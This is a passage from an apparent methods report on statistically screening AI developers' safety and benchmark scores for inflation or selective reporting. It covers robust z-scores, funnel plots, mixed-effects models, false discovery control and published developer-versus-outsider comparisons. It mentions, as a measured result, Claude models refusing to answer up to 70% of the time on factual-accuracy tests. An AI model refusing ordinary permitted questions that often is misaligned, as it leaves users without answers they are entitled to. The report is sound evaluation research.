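Robust estimates work better in that case because a few extreme results have little effect on them. A reviewer can use the median as the centre and measure the spread with the scaled median absolute deviation, or MADe. This is the median distance of the results from their median, multiplied by 1.483 to match the standard deviation of normal data. In the example, the median is 6.30%, the MADe is 1.33 points and the developer's z is −4.0. With two counts of 5 in the pool, z would still be −3.6.

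ISO also describes Algorithm A, which starts from the same estimates. It moves any result more than 1.5 standard deviations from the centre to exactly 1.5, recalculates the estimates, and repeats until they stop changing. It gives −3.9 here. Algorithm A suits pools in which fewer than 20% of the results are outliers. The MADe works even when nearly half are, but with fewer than 30 participants it tends to underestimate the spread, which makes outliers look more extreme than they are.

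The remaining option is to fix the standard deviation before the results arrive, using earlier rounds of the same test. According to ISO (2022), the current edition of the standard, it is generally better to set the criterion independently of the participants' results. When the criterion comes from the current results, the scheme flags a fairly constant share of participants, however good or bad they are. But a standard deviation from earlier rounds is useful only if the rounds are similar. Safety testers keep changing their models, attacks and graders, so an old figure may not apply to the new round.

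The table shows how the choice affects the developer's z.

| Basis of the comparison | Centre | Standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other seven, sampling error only | 6.63% | 1.11 | −5.1 |
| Other seven, with 2 points assumed between evaluators | 6.63% | 2.29 | −2.5 |
| Other seven, using their own spread | 6.63% | 1.01 | −5.6 |
| All eight, mean and standard deviation | 5.93% | 2.18 | −2.3 |
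| All eight, median and MADe | 6.30% | 1.33 | −4.0 |
| All eight, Algorithm A | 6.34% | 1.37 | −3.9 |

A reviewer can ignore the −2.3, which is an artefact of the method. But the −2.5 reflects a real possibility that outside evaluators happened to agree unusually well in this round, and a reviewer with good evidence from earlier rounds should take it seriously.

### Scores from proficiency testing

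Laboratory schemes have turned these ideas into fixed rules. The organiser sets an assigned value, the best available estimate of the right answer, and a standard deviation for assessment, σ. A laboratory's z is its result minus the assigned value, divided by σ. A result is acceptable if |z| is at most 2, gives a warning signal if |z| is between 2 and 3, and gives an action signal if |z| is 3 or more. If competent laboratories' results are normally distributed around the assigned value with standard deviation σ, about 5% of their z-scores will fall outside ±2 and about 0.3% outside ±3.

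When σ comes from the participants' own results, ISO recommends setting a minimum σ so that laboratories don't receive flags for trivial differences when everyone else agrees closely. In its example, a scheme for counting the threads in fabric treats errors below 4 threads per centimetre as insignificant and sets the minimum σ at 1.3. A safety screen could similarly treat gaps of less than 3 points as insignificant and set the minimum σ at 1 point.

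The assigned value may itself be uncertain, particularly when it is the average of a few participants. If its standard uncertainty *u* is more than 0.3 times σ, the organiser can use the z′ (z-prime) score instead:

z′ = (result − assigned value) / √(σ² + *u*²)

For an ordinary average of results from *n* similar evaluators, *u* is σ/√*n*, so the correction matters in any pool of fewer than 12. In the example, a σ of 2.29 points gives a *u* of 0.87 points for the seven outside evaluators, and the developer's z′ is −2.3. That would be a warning signal, and the standard advises a laboratory that receives one to check its procedures.

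The zeta score asks whether a participant's result is consistent with its own stated uncertainty, so it replaces σ with that uncertainty:

ζ = (result − assigned value) / √(*u*(result)² + *u*(assigned value)²)

A developer that found 5 successes in 500 requests might publish a standard error of 0.45 points. Combined with the assigned value's uncertainty of 0.87 points, this gives a ζ of about −5.8. ISO cautions that a bad zeta score can mean that the result is wrong, that the stated uncertainty is too small, or both. Here, a moderate z′ with an extreme ζ suggests at least that the developer's standard error leaves out important sources of variation, such as the grader, which is a mistake an honest developer could easily make.

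Developers can also bring their zeta scores closer to zero by stating a larger uncertainty. If the developer had claimed a standard uncertainty of 2 points, ζ would have been only −2.6. Organisers can guard against this by querying any stated uncertainty above 1.5 times the participants' robust standard deviation, although such a figure may be valid.

### Funnel plots

The example is tidy because every evaluator used 500 requests. Real evaluators use different numbers, and a small test should have more room to vary than a large one. Funnel plots, which health services use to compare hospitals, show this directly. *Detecting and Visualizing Outliers in Provider Profiling Using Funnel Plots* lists their four components: the result being compared, a target, a measure of precision and the control limits. The target is a horizontal line, and the limits above and below it draw closer together as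 precision increases:

limits = target ± *k* × sampling error

With *k* = 3 and a target of 6.63%, the lower limit is 3.3% for a test of 500 requests and 5.0% for a test of 2,000. For 100 requests, the limit is negative, so no result could fall below it.

Limits also cannot match an intended false positive rate exactly, because successful attacks come in whole numbers. *Specifying the Probability Characteristics of Funnel Plot Control Limits* (Manktelow and Seaton, 2012) examined this problem for hospital deaths. The problem is worst for very small tests. An honest evaluator with 50 requests would find no successful attacks about 3% of the time, so a strict rule would not flag even a perfect score. A test needs at least 101 requests for the probability of a perfect score by chance to fall below 1 in 1,000.

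Hospitals, like evaluators, usually vary more than sampling error predicts. In *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012) described how England's health regulator dealt with this excess spread, or over-dispersion. They attribute it to several causes, including poor adjustment for differences between patients and real differences in the quality of care. To stop outliers from inflating the estimate of the spread, they winsorise the z-scores, replacing the most extreme 10% at each end with the value at that cut-off. This works for 168 hospital trusts but not for eight evaluators, because 10% of eight is less than one report.

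The regulator could then widen the limits in two ways. The multiplicative method multiplies the sampling error by a constant, √φ, where φ is the average of the squared z-scores. The additive method replaces the sampling error with √(*s*² + τ²), as in the example above. For a test of 500 requests, a √φ of 2.06 and a τ of 2 points give the same limits, but for larger tests the limits differ. Suppose another evaluator used 5,000 requests and reported 4.0%. That report's z-score would be −3.6 with the multiplicative method and −1.3 with the additive one.

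The additive method probably suits safety reports better. Longer tests don't reduce the variance between evaluators, so the limits should stop narrowing at some point. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that the additive method usually fitted hospital data better too. When they compared death rates after emergency admission in 2006, only the additive version of the widened limits flagged Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust whose poor care later led to a public inquiry.

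A report inside the widened limits is not unusual compared with the other reports, but it may still differ from them for a real reason. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, a study of Dutch intensive care units, warns that systematic differences may remain among units inside the widened limits. If a reviewer sets τ high enough to cover every lenient grader, the screen will not flag any of them.

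### Low rates need a different scale

In the eight-evaluator example with τ at 2 points, the additive method gives a lower three-standard-deviation limit of 6.63 − 6.87, or −0.24%, so it would not flag even a developer that reported no successful attacks.

A water-testing example in ISO shows the same problem. The organiser prepared a sample containing 4.0 micrograms per litre of a regulated substance. The participants' robust mean was 3.2 and σ was 1.1, so a laboratory that found none of it would have been within three standard deviations of the mean. The scheme therefore also fails any result below 10% of the known concentration. Safety testers can't use this rule because they have no known true rate.

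A more general solution is to change the scale. ISO suggests a logarithmic transformation for some skewed measurements, and Spiegelhalter and colleagues used square roots for hospital deaths. The square root of the developer's count is 2.24, compared with 5.76 for the average of the others. On this scale, the sampling error is about 0.5 and a τ of 2 points becomes about 0.87, so z is −3.5 instead of −2.5. The developer is now below the lower limit, which is about 1.5%.

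Both calculations use the same data and the same assumed 2 points, but on the square root scale the expected spread between evaluators shrinks as the rate falls. That is reasonable if lenient graders miss a constant proportion of successful attacks. The reviewer has to choose the scale before seeing the results, because the choice can determine whether the report is flagged.

### Mixed-effects models

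A mixed-effects model treats each evaluator's underlying rate as a draw from a common distribution and estimates the width of that distribution along with its other parameters. It can include many AI models and evaluators, handle missing results and weight each test by its size. Clinical trial monitors already use such models, and *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring* describes their use on a trial with a fraudulent centre.

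The beta-binomial model is a natural choice for counts of successful attacks. In this model, each evaluator's set-up has its own attack success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 100%. The evaluator's count is a binomial draw at that rate. With a mean of 6.63% and a standard deviation of 2 points between evaluators, the probability of 5 or fewer successes in 500 requests is about 0.03%, or one in 3,300. The plain z-score of −2.5 corresponds to a probability of one in 140. The beta-binomial model is more convincing because it cannot produce negative rates and makes rates near zero suitably rare.

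Mixed-effects models also shrink extreme results towards the average:

estimated rate = average + τ²/(τ² + *s*²) × (reported rate − average)

This formula uses the simpler normal version of the model. For the developer, the fraction is 0.76, and the estimated rate in a very long test of its set-up is 2.3%. An evaluator that found no successes in 50 requests would have an estimated rate of 5.0%, because so small a test gives little information about its set-up. Ranking evaluators by these estimates keeps tiny tests from filling the top of the list.

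Fneish, Ellenberger and colleagues (2023), in *Application of Statistical Methods for Central Statistical Monitoring*, point out that existing mixed-effects and beta-binomial methods treat some variation between trial centres as normal and look for a few centres that don't belong. These methods require a stronger assumption about how centres vary than the paper's method, which makes none. The paper's method compares every centre with the overall average and corrects for the number of comparisons, but they acknowledge that it may flag more centres than necessary when some variation is acceptable.

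The method was applied to 15 centres in a German register of multiple sclerosis patients. Four centres were significantly above average in the share of patients with adverse events. The highest had reported events in 38% of its patients, compared with 0 to 24% at the other centres. A closer look showed that it had counted reactions to COVID-19 vaccines, so the gap reflected a difference in definitions. An AI safety evaluator could stand out in the same way if it defined a successful attack differently from other evaluators.

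The most flattering report possible is one of zero successes. Models of this kind usually work with the log-odds of a rate, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which has no finite value when the rate is zero. Fneish and colleagues handled this with a Bayesian version whose prior gives extremely large differences a low probability. In their simulations, it detected deviating centres better than the two alternatives they tried when centres had fewer than 50 patients.

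These comparisons are weaker when the pool is small. Hatayama and Yasui (2020) note in *Bayesian central statistical monitoring using finite mixture models in multicenter clinical trials* that existing monitoring methods assume a large number of sites, for example 100 or more, of which few are atypical. They propose a Bayesian method for smaller trials. However, eight reports contain little information about τ, so the result of any method will depend largely on what the analyst assumed beforehand.

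### Predicting a score from other tests

All of these methods need several evaluators to have run the same test. When only the developer has run it, a reviewer can still ask whether the score fits the model's results on other tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a formula for this:

predicted score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the difficulty of the test and α controls how sharply scores rise with ability. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, not the standard deviation used in laboratory schemes. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the test should score 50%. The computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the known scores together. The residual is the reported score minus the predicted one.

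The method works even when models have few benchmarks in common. The study fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks with 1,324 scores, about 19% of the possible combinations, after dropping models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. To check a developer's report, a reviewer would leave out the reported score, fit the remaining scores and predict the missing one. In the example, outside evaluators measured the model's resistance to attacks at 93.4%, and the developer reported 99.0%. If the other scores predicted about 93%, the residual, or reported score minus predicted score, would be roughly 6 points.

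The predictions are too rough for a 6-point gap to be unusual. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variance on average. If scores on such a benchmark had a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical prediction error would be about 9 points. A raw gap in points is also misleading near 0 or 100%, where the curve is flat and even large differences in ability barely change the score.

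A large residual can also have an innocent cause. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The study takes this as weak evidence that the companies had specialised in different skills. The formula also reduces each model to a single ability, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found too simple for safety scores. For safety tests, the method could suggest which reports an outsider should repeat first, but its results alone would be weak grounds for flagging a report.

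### Several results from one developer

A developer that slightly inflates every test may never produce one extreme score. The reviewer can add up the evidence with a formula that Spiegelhalter and colleagues give for hospital indicators. For *n* results with an average z of *z̄* and an average correlation of *c*:

combined z = √*n* × *z̄* / √(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

Five independent results with a z of −1.5 each combine to −3.4, although none would attract attention alone. If the results have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the developer used the same lenient grader for all five tests, the combined z is only −1.9, so treating them as independent would overstate the evidence. ISO also warns against averaging scores across different measurements, because a good average can hide a serious bias in one of them.

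A report can combine individually ordinary results in an unusual way. Valdes-Marquez, Hopewell and colleagues (2013), in *Central statistical monitoring in multicentre clinical trials*, measure how far a trial centre lies from the others on several indicators together, using robust estimates of how the indicators vary together. Suppose evaluators who find fewer successful attacks also tend to find more refusals of harmless requests, because they test the model with stricter instructions. A developer that reports few of both would then depart from the usual pattern. If the attack success rate and the share of harmless requests answered had a correlation of 0.7, a combination at least as unusual as z-scores of −1.5 and +1.5, respectively, would occur by chance in about one in 1,800 reports.

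### Screening many reports at once

The more reports a reviewer screens, the more will look unusual by chance. With independent comparisons and a 5% false positive rate, even a pool of eight honest evaluators has a 34% chance of producing at least one flag.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues illustrate the effect with changes in the rate of MRSA, a drug-resistant infection, at 168 hospital trusts. Sixteen trusts lay outside the 95% limits, but about 8.4 would be expected there by chance alone, so roughly half of the sixteen may have been false positives. Three trusts lay outside the 99.8% limits, where about 0.3 would be expected by chance. Spiegelhalter and colleagues also criticise HealthGrades, an American rating system that flags hospitals outside 90% limits, and estimate that between a third and a half of the hospitals it flags are false positives.

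The strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of reports. This limits the chance of even one false flag but misses many real outliers. A reviewer who can tolerate some wasted audits may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are due to chance. The usual method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, starts with each report's p-value, the probability that an honest report would look at least as extreme. The reviewer chooses an acceptable false discovery rate, *q*, and ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest. The reviewer then finds the last p-value that is no larger than its rank times *q*/*m*, and flags that report and every report ranked before it.

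Suppose the developer in the example is one of 40 under review. The five smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.003, 0.007, 0.012 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.1. The developer's p-value is 0.007, which corresponds to its z of −2.5. An uncorrected 5% rule would flag all five reports, but it would flag about two even if all 40 were honest. Bonferroni's correction sets the limit at 0.00125 and flags only one. With *q* at 10%, the limits for the first five ranks are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01 and 0.0125, so the reviewer flags three reports, including the developer's.

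The developer might reasonably object that its flag depends on other companies' reports. If the report with a p-value of 0.003 had been unremarkable, the developer's would have ranked second, missed the limit of 0.005 and not been flagged. The method controls errors across the whole batch and doesn't guarantee that each report faces the same standard. Calculating the p-value better may matter more than the choice of correction. The beta-binomial model gave the developer a p-value of about 0.0003, small enough for a flag under any of these rules.

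No correction can fix a p-value that leaves out the between-evaluator variance. The false discovery rate counts only flags that are due to chance, so it leaves out any honest reports that were flagged because they really do differ from the pool.

### Flagging one direction or both

Laboratory schemes flag results that are too high or too low, because either error can harm a customer. A screen for inflated safety reports mainly needs to catch results that are too favorable, so it can use a one-sided rule. At a 5% false positive rate, a one-sided rule flags attack success rates with z below −1.64, while a two-sided rule flags those with z below −1.96 or above 1.96. The p-values above are one-sided. Two-sided p-values would be twice as large, and the 10% false discovery rule would then flag only one of the 40 reports.

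Unflattering outliers still deserve some attention. An outside evaluator that reports an attack success rate of 20% when everyone else finds about 7% may have a faulty grader, or may have found an attack that the others missed. Such a report also increases the standard deviation, which makes flattering outliers harder to detect unless the reviewer uses robust estimates. Spiegelhalter and colleagues were as interested in hospital trusts with unexpectedly low death rates as in those with high ones, partly because other hospitals might learn from them.

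A reviewer might sensibly flag flattering results for an enhanced audit and send unflattering ones back to the evaluator with a question about method. The reviewer has to decide this before seeing the results. A reviewer who chooses the direction of the one-sided 5% rule after seeing which way each report leans will flag 10% of honest reports.

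## Do developers report better scores than independent evaluators measure?

On average, developers' scores seem to be a few points better than those outsiders publish for the same model on the same test, though the gap varies widely. These matched pairs are the best evidence on this question, but they mostly cover tests of science, mathematics, coding and general knowledge, where a high score makes the developer look good. None of the three comparisons below estimates the gap separately for safety tests.

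### Eight developers on one test

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of AI models, checked reported scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. It took the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the reported score with its own. It divided each gap by the standard error of its own score to get a z-score.

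| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
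| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

None of the gaps is statistically significant at the 5% level. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. It also found no evidence that developers had raised their scores by asking each question many times and submitting the most common answer.

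However, the test could easily have missed modest inflation. With standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, a gap had to reach about 4 to 6 points to be significant. If seven of these developers had each added 2 points to their scores, the test would still have had about a 40% chance of finding no significant gap.

Six of the eight reported scores were higher than Epoch's. Mistral had not published a score for its model, so Epoch used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. Without it, six of the seven scores were higher. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch's, at least six of seven would be higher about 6% of the time. The seven gaps average 1.1 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.9 to 3.1. An average inflation of 1 or 2 points on GPQA Diamond is quite possible, but an average of 5 is unlikely.

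These calculations use Epoch's standard errors, which are only a rough guide. The standard errors appear to include variation from the choice of questions, which cannot explain a gap between two evaluators who used the same questions, but they leave out random variation in the developers' own runs.

Llama 4 Maverick, from the model family for which LeCun admitted that results were fudged, has the largest positive gap. But the gap is only one standard error, and chance alone would produce one at least that large, in either direction, about a third of the time. Epoch also warns that it checked only one model per developer on one benchmark, and that it would not notice a systematic error in its own method.

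### Matched pairs on fifteen benchmarks

*Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026) made a wider comparison and found a larger gap. Across 194 matched pairs on 15 benchmarks, developers' scores were on average 5.0 percentage points higher than independent evaluators' scores, with a 95% interval of 3.51 to 6.55. Donahue carried out the project as a fellow of SPAR, an AI safety research programme, mainly to measure the difference in capability between American and Chinese models.

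According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, the scores came from three databases: 5,031 from Artificial Analysis, which tests models itself; 2,315 from LLM Stats, which collects the scores that developers publish; and 353 from Epoch AI, about half of them from developers. If each pair used two scores, only about 5% of all the scores were paired, mostly because few benchmarks appeared in more than one database.

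The databases use different names for the same model, so Donahue had a language model match them. It grouped the names of each developer, then the names of that developer's models, and gave each match a confidence score. If the score was below 0.85, the software queried the language model three more times. It accepted the match if all three answers agreed, and otherwise rejected it or marked it for manual review. Benchmark names went through the same process. This was meant to avoid errors such as pairing a score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest with one on the 2025 contest.

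Each pair then received a quality tier. Gold pairs had the same model version, benchmark and test set-up. For Silver pairs, it was unclear whether one of these matched, and Bronze pairs had set-ups known to differ. The score gap in a Bronze pair might come entirely from the difference in set-up, so an average for Gold pairs alone would be better evidence of inflation than one that included the other tiers.

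The software also flagged any pair whose gap was more than three standard deviations from the average for its benchmark, to keep data-entry errors from distorting the results. An auditor screening for misleading reports would use this flag differently, because an extreme gap might be the one to examine. Benchmarks had about 13 pairs on average, so some may have had too few for this rule to flag anything.

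Donahue's own audit of the method lists 27 issues. The most serious include a bias towards choosing reasoning versions of a model (those that work through a problem at length before answering), rough rules for putting scores on a common scale, and arbitrary outlier thresholds. A single AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, verified the matches, so any consistent mistake it made could have affected many pairs.

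The interval of 3.51 to 6.55 may also be too narrow. Gaps on the same benchmark probably share causes, such as a difference between the developers' usual software and the independent evaluator's. If Donahue's calculation treated the pairs as independent, but gaps on the same benchmark had a correlation of 0.1, the interval would widen to about 2.8 to 7.3. It would still exclude zero, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap.

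The project's website gives two p-values for whether American and Chinese developers differ in how much they over-report. The main results page, SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), gives 0.29, while Donahue's description of the project gives 0.13 from a Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks. Neither is significant, but that does not show that the two groups over-report equally. The published interval implies that individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Even if the pairs were split evenly between the two countries, the difference in average inflation would have to be at least about 3 points to be significant.

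According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in private testing that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed worse than DeepSeek's technical report suggested. But if the Center used different questions from DeepSeek, the two results are separate estimates of the model's ability rather than a matched pair.

### How both results can hold

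Epoch found a gap of about 1 point on GPQA Diamond, which was not significant, while Donahue found an average gap of 5 points across 15 benchmarks. These results are compatible. GPQA Diamond is fairly simple to run, because the model picks from fixed answers and the grader only checks the choice. Other benchmarks may involve tools, long tasks or answers that are harder to grade, which gives two evaluators more chances to run or grade them differently.

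The average may also come mostly from a minority of large gaps. SPAR describes the gaps as skewed to the right, meaning a few are much larger than the rest. If 150 of the 194 pairs had a gap of 1 point and the other 44 averaged nearly 19, the overall average would still be 5.0. SPAR's example of a matched pair is Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, for which the developer reported 83.7% on GPQA Diamond and Artificial Analysis measured 83.5%. The website calls this 0.2-point gap typical of the overall average, which can't be right when the average is 5.0, but most pairs may well be about that close.

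Neither result shows how much of the gap is inflation, because an outside score may not be a fair repeat of the developer's test. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a shared format and public database for evaluation results, gives the example of Meta's LLaMA 65B. Evaluators have published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for it on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the 14.9-point difference came from the test software.

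Outsiders can also publish scores that are too low. Batzner and colleagues reran published tests from HELM, a well-known evaluation project, and compared the answers one by one. On a reasoning test, HELM's records for the model Pythia contained blank answers, which had been scored as zero. In the rerun, the model did answer, and its scores were low but above zero. Anyone who compared a developer's correct score with HELM's would have wrongly concluded that the developer's score was inflated.

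Developers also inflate some scores without intending to mislead. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested how the wording of the instruction affected the scores of embedding models, which convert text into numbers for uses such as search. Most models' reported scores were above the median across plausible wordings. A developer might have published the result for the wording that worked best during development. An outsider who chose an ordinary wording would then tend to get a lower score.

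Suppose a developer reports a score 12 points above an independent evaluator's. If the average gap across all benchmarks is 5 points and the standard deviation is 11, this gap is only 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a screen that pooled the benchmarks would not flag it. But 12 points would be remarkable on a test like GPQA Diamond, where gaps are usually small. Reviewers therefore need a separate average and standard deviation for each benchmark, and most benchmarks have too few pairs of developer and independent scores to calculate them.

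### Few results have a second source

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) shows how rarely a developer and a third party both report results for the same model on the same benchmark. In June 2026 its collection, drawn from the Every Eval Ever database, held 101,955 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. These covered 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark. Of those combinations, 98.2% had results from only one party, and 180, or about one in 280, had results from both the developer and a third party.

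Developers' own reports show a similar shortage. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight language models. Only eight included any third-party evaluation, and 22 copied some or all of their scores for competing models from other reports. Copied scores are a problem for screening because matching numbers in two reports may look like independent agreement when one developer has repeated the other's figure.

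Existing collections could provide more matched pairs. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) gathered 5,371 scores that developers published on 148 benchmarks, and used 5,441 scores from Artificial Analysis on 14 benchmarks as a reference. They were studying how to combine benchmarks into a ranking, but the two sets could also be compared to look for gaps. The comparison would need care because Lin and Lin found conflicting test protocols within 38 of the benchmarks.

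When several organisations report a result, they often disagree. Reuel and colleagues identified 181 groups of scores in which more than one organisation had reported the same model, benchmark and metric. In 94 of them (51.9%), the highest and lowest scores differed by more than 5% of the scale (more than 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100).

The same paper also reports a difference that large in only 7.2% of the about 900 model-benchmark combinations that had several reporting parties. The 51.9% is the share of the 181 groups in which scores could be compared on the same metric. Even if every group belonged to a different combination, about 700 combinations would have had no scores to compare. Those combinations could not count as disagreements, but they still lower the 7.2% figure. The 51.9% is therefore the better measure of how often comparable scores disagree.

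The comparison includes disagreements between outside evaluators and ignores which score was higher, so it doesn't measure how often developers inflate their scores. For example, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Neither organisation developed the model, and they may have tested different versions, since Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes.

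In another case, GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a mathematics test, ranged from 84.7% on LLM Stats to 98.9% from Artificial Analysis. LLM Stats collects developers' own figures, so if the 84.7% came from OpenAI, the company reported a lower score than Artificial Analysis did.

The 5% threshold also ignores sampling error, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. Two of the repeat runs of LiveMCPBench described earlier would differ by more than 5 points about half the time. But on a test with thousands of questions, the rule would miss a 4-point difference that could be far too large to be due to chance.

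The gap between the highest and lowest scores also tends to grow with the number of organisations testing a model. If honest evaluators' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, two evaluators will differ by more than 5 points about 8% of the time, but the highest and lowest of five will differ by that much about 39% of the time. A fixed threshold therefore makes models tested by more organisations look more disputed. The z-scores in the previous section avoid this problem.

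Some of the disagreements may come from faulty matching. When Reuel and colleagues checked 200 model names and 200 benchmark names by hand, their software had correctly identified 98.3% of the models but only 77.4% of the benchmarks. The software creates false disagreements when it treats two benchmarks as one, and misses matching pairs when it treats one benchmark as two.

Published results rarely include enough detail to show why developer and third-party scores differ. Reuel and colleagues checked the 180 combinations with both kinds of result for basic settings such as maximum answer length and the randomness of the model's output. On average, the third-party records contained 16.6% of this information, and the developers' records contained none.

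### Safety benchmarks

Reuel and colleagues found that only 0.8% of reporting on safety benchmarks came solely from developers, compared with 15.1% for benchmarks of AI agents and 12.5% for general benchmarks. The low share for safety benchmarks does not necessarily mean that outsiders have checked nearly all of the developers' safety claims.

But the other 99.2% includes every model that only outsiders tested. If a university runs a public safety benchmark on 200 models and no developer publishes a score, the share of developer-only reporting is zero, even though nobody has checked any developer's claim.

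The figure also leaves out tests that developers never publish. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues write in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025) that a significant part of alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, happens inside companies such as Anthropic and is published late or not at all.

Every Eval Ever can miss even published results because it relies on contributions and on software that collects results from known sources. A result from a developer's private test could appear in a model card and never reach the database. The 0.8% probably reflects who uses public safety benchmarks more than how well outsiders can check developers' most important safety claims.

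### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their internal safety tests on each other's public models and, for comparison, on their own. Both published their findings on 27 August. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

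Anthropic and OpenAI each found that the other's models matched or beat its own on some measures. In Anthropic's report, Bowman and colleagues found that o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as or better than Anthropic's models overall, although GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models did best at following a developer's instructions over a conflicting user request. The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, and they refused to answer as much as 70% of the time on tests of factual accuracy.

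These findings are mildly reassuring about the companies' good faith. They don't show whether either company reports better scores for its own models than an outsider would, because the companies ran different tests:

| Test | Run by OpenAI | Run by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal tests | All six models | None |
| Anthropic's internal tests | None | All six models |

A matched pair needs two evaluators to score the same model on the same test. If OpenAI's test gave o3 a better result than Anthropic's did, the cause could be favouritism, an easier test or a different grader. Both companies warned against precise comparisons. Bowman and colleagues called the absolute values of their main scores "not meaningful" because they depended heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts.

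The tests may not have treated the two companies' models equally either. OpenAI wrote the conversations for its test of conflicting instructions by looking for weaknesses in its own models, then replayed them to Claude. That probably made the test easier for Claude, which may have had different weaknesses. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 graded the conversations, including its own. It usually wasn't shown the models' names, but it may still have favored its own conversations. OpenAI also tested Claude mostly with extended reasoning on, while Anthropic left it off in the tests run by its automated auditor.

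The companies could make the exercise a proper comparison by exchanging their tests. If each company ran both sets on all six models, with the same prompts, settings and graders, every model would have a first-party and a third-party score on every test.

Comparing two developers' results would not show which one favoured its own models. Suppose OpenAI's results put its models 6 points further ahead of Claude than Anthropic's results did on the same test. OpenAI might have favoured its own models by 6 points, Anthropic might have favoured Claude by 6, or each might have favoured its own by 3. All three would produce the same 6-point difference, so distinguishing them would require a third evaluator with no model in the test, such as the UK AISI, to run the test too.

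## Can statistics show that results were left out?

A matched pair can only test a score the developer has published, so it cannot reveal results the developer withheld. Statistics can still sometimes detect selective reporting, because choosing results by how good they look leaves a pattern in the published ones. But the pattern is usually faint, and most methods for finding it need information that AI developers rarely publish.

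Reporting only the best of several runs inflates a score, so the score should fall when someone else repeats the test. Leaving whole tests out of a report is harder to detect, because the published scores may all be accurate.

### The best of several attempts

Suppose that a model's score varies from run to run in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ, and that the developer runs the test *N* times and publishes the best score. The best score is below a given value only if all *N* scores are, so its distribution follows from multiplying the probabilities for single runs. On average, the best score exceeds the model's true average by:

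expected excess = σ × ∫ *x* · *N* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)^(*N* − 1) d*x*

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of a result below *x*. For ten attempts the integral is 1.54, so with a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected best score is about 3.1 points too high. For attack success rates, the best of ten would be about 3.1 points too low.

| Attempts | Expected excess, in standard deviations | Expected excess if σ is 2 points | Chance that a one-sided 5% rule flags the best |
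|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 10% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 | 23% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 | 40% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 | 75% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 92% |

The last column is optimistic because it assumes that the reviewer knows the model's true average and that honest evaluators differ only by chance. If differences in graders and software add a standard deviation of 4 points between evaluators, the chance of flagging the best of ten falls from 40% to about 15%. Even without those differences, the chance is only about 1% if the reviewer uses a threshold of three standard deviations.

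Repeating the test doesn't establish whether results were left out either. An auditor who ran it hundreds of times would learn the true average almost exactly and find that the published score was above it, typically by 1.5 standard deviations. But an honest developer that ran the test once would get a score at least that high about 6% of the time.

The excess has a practical limit because it grows slowly with the number of attempts. In the table, going from 10 attempts to 50 adds only 1.4 points. In the earlier example of eight evaluators, the developer reported an attack success rate of 1.0%, while the others averaged 6.6%. Even with a fresh set of 500 requests each time, the developer would have needed more than a billion attempts to get that result by luck. A reviewer can therefore rule out lucky reruns for a very large gap, but not for a gap of a few points.

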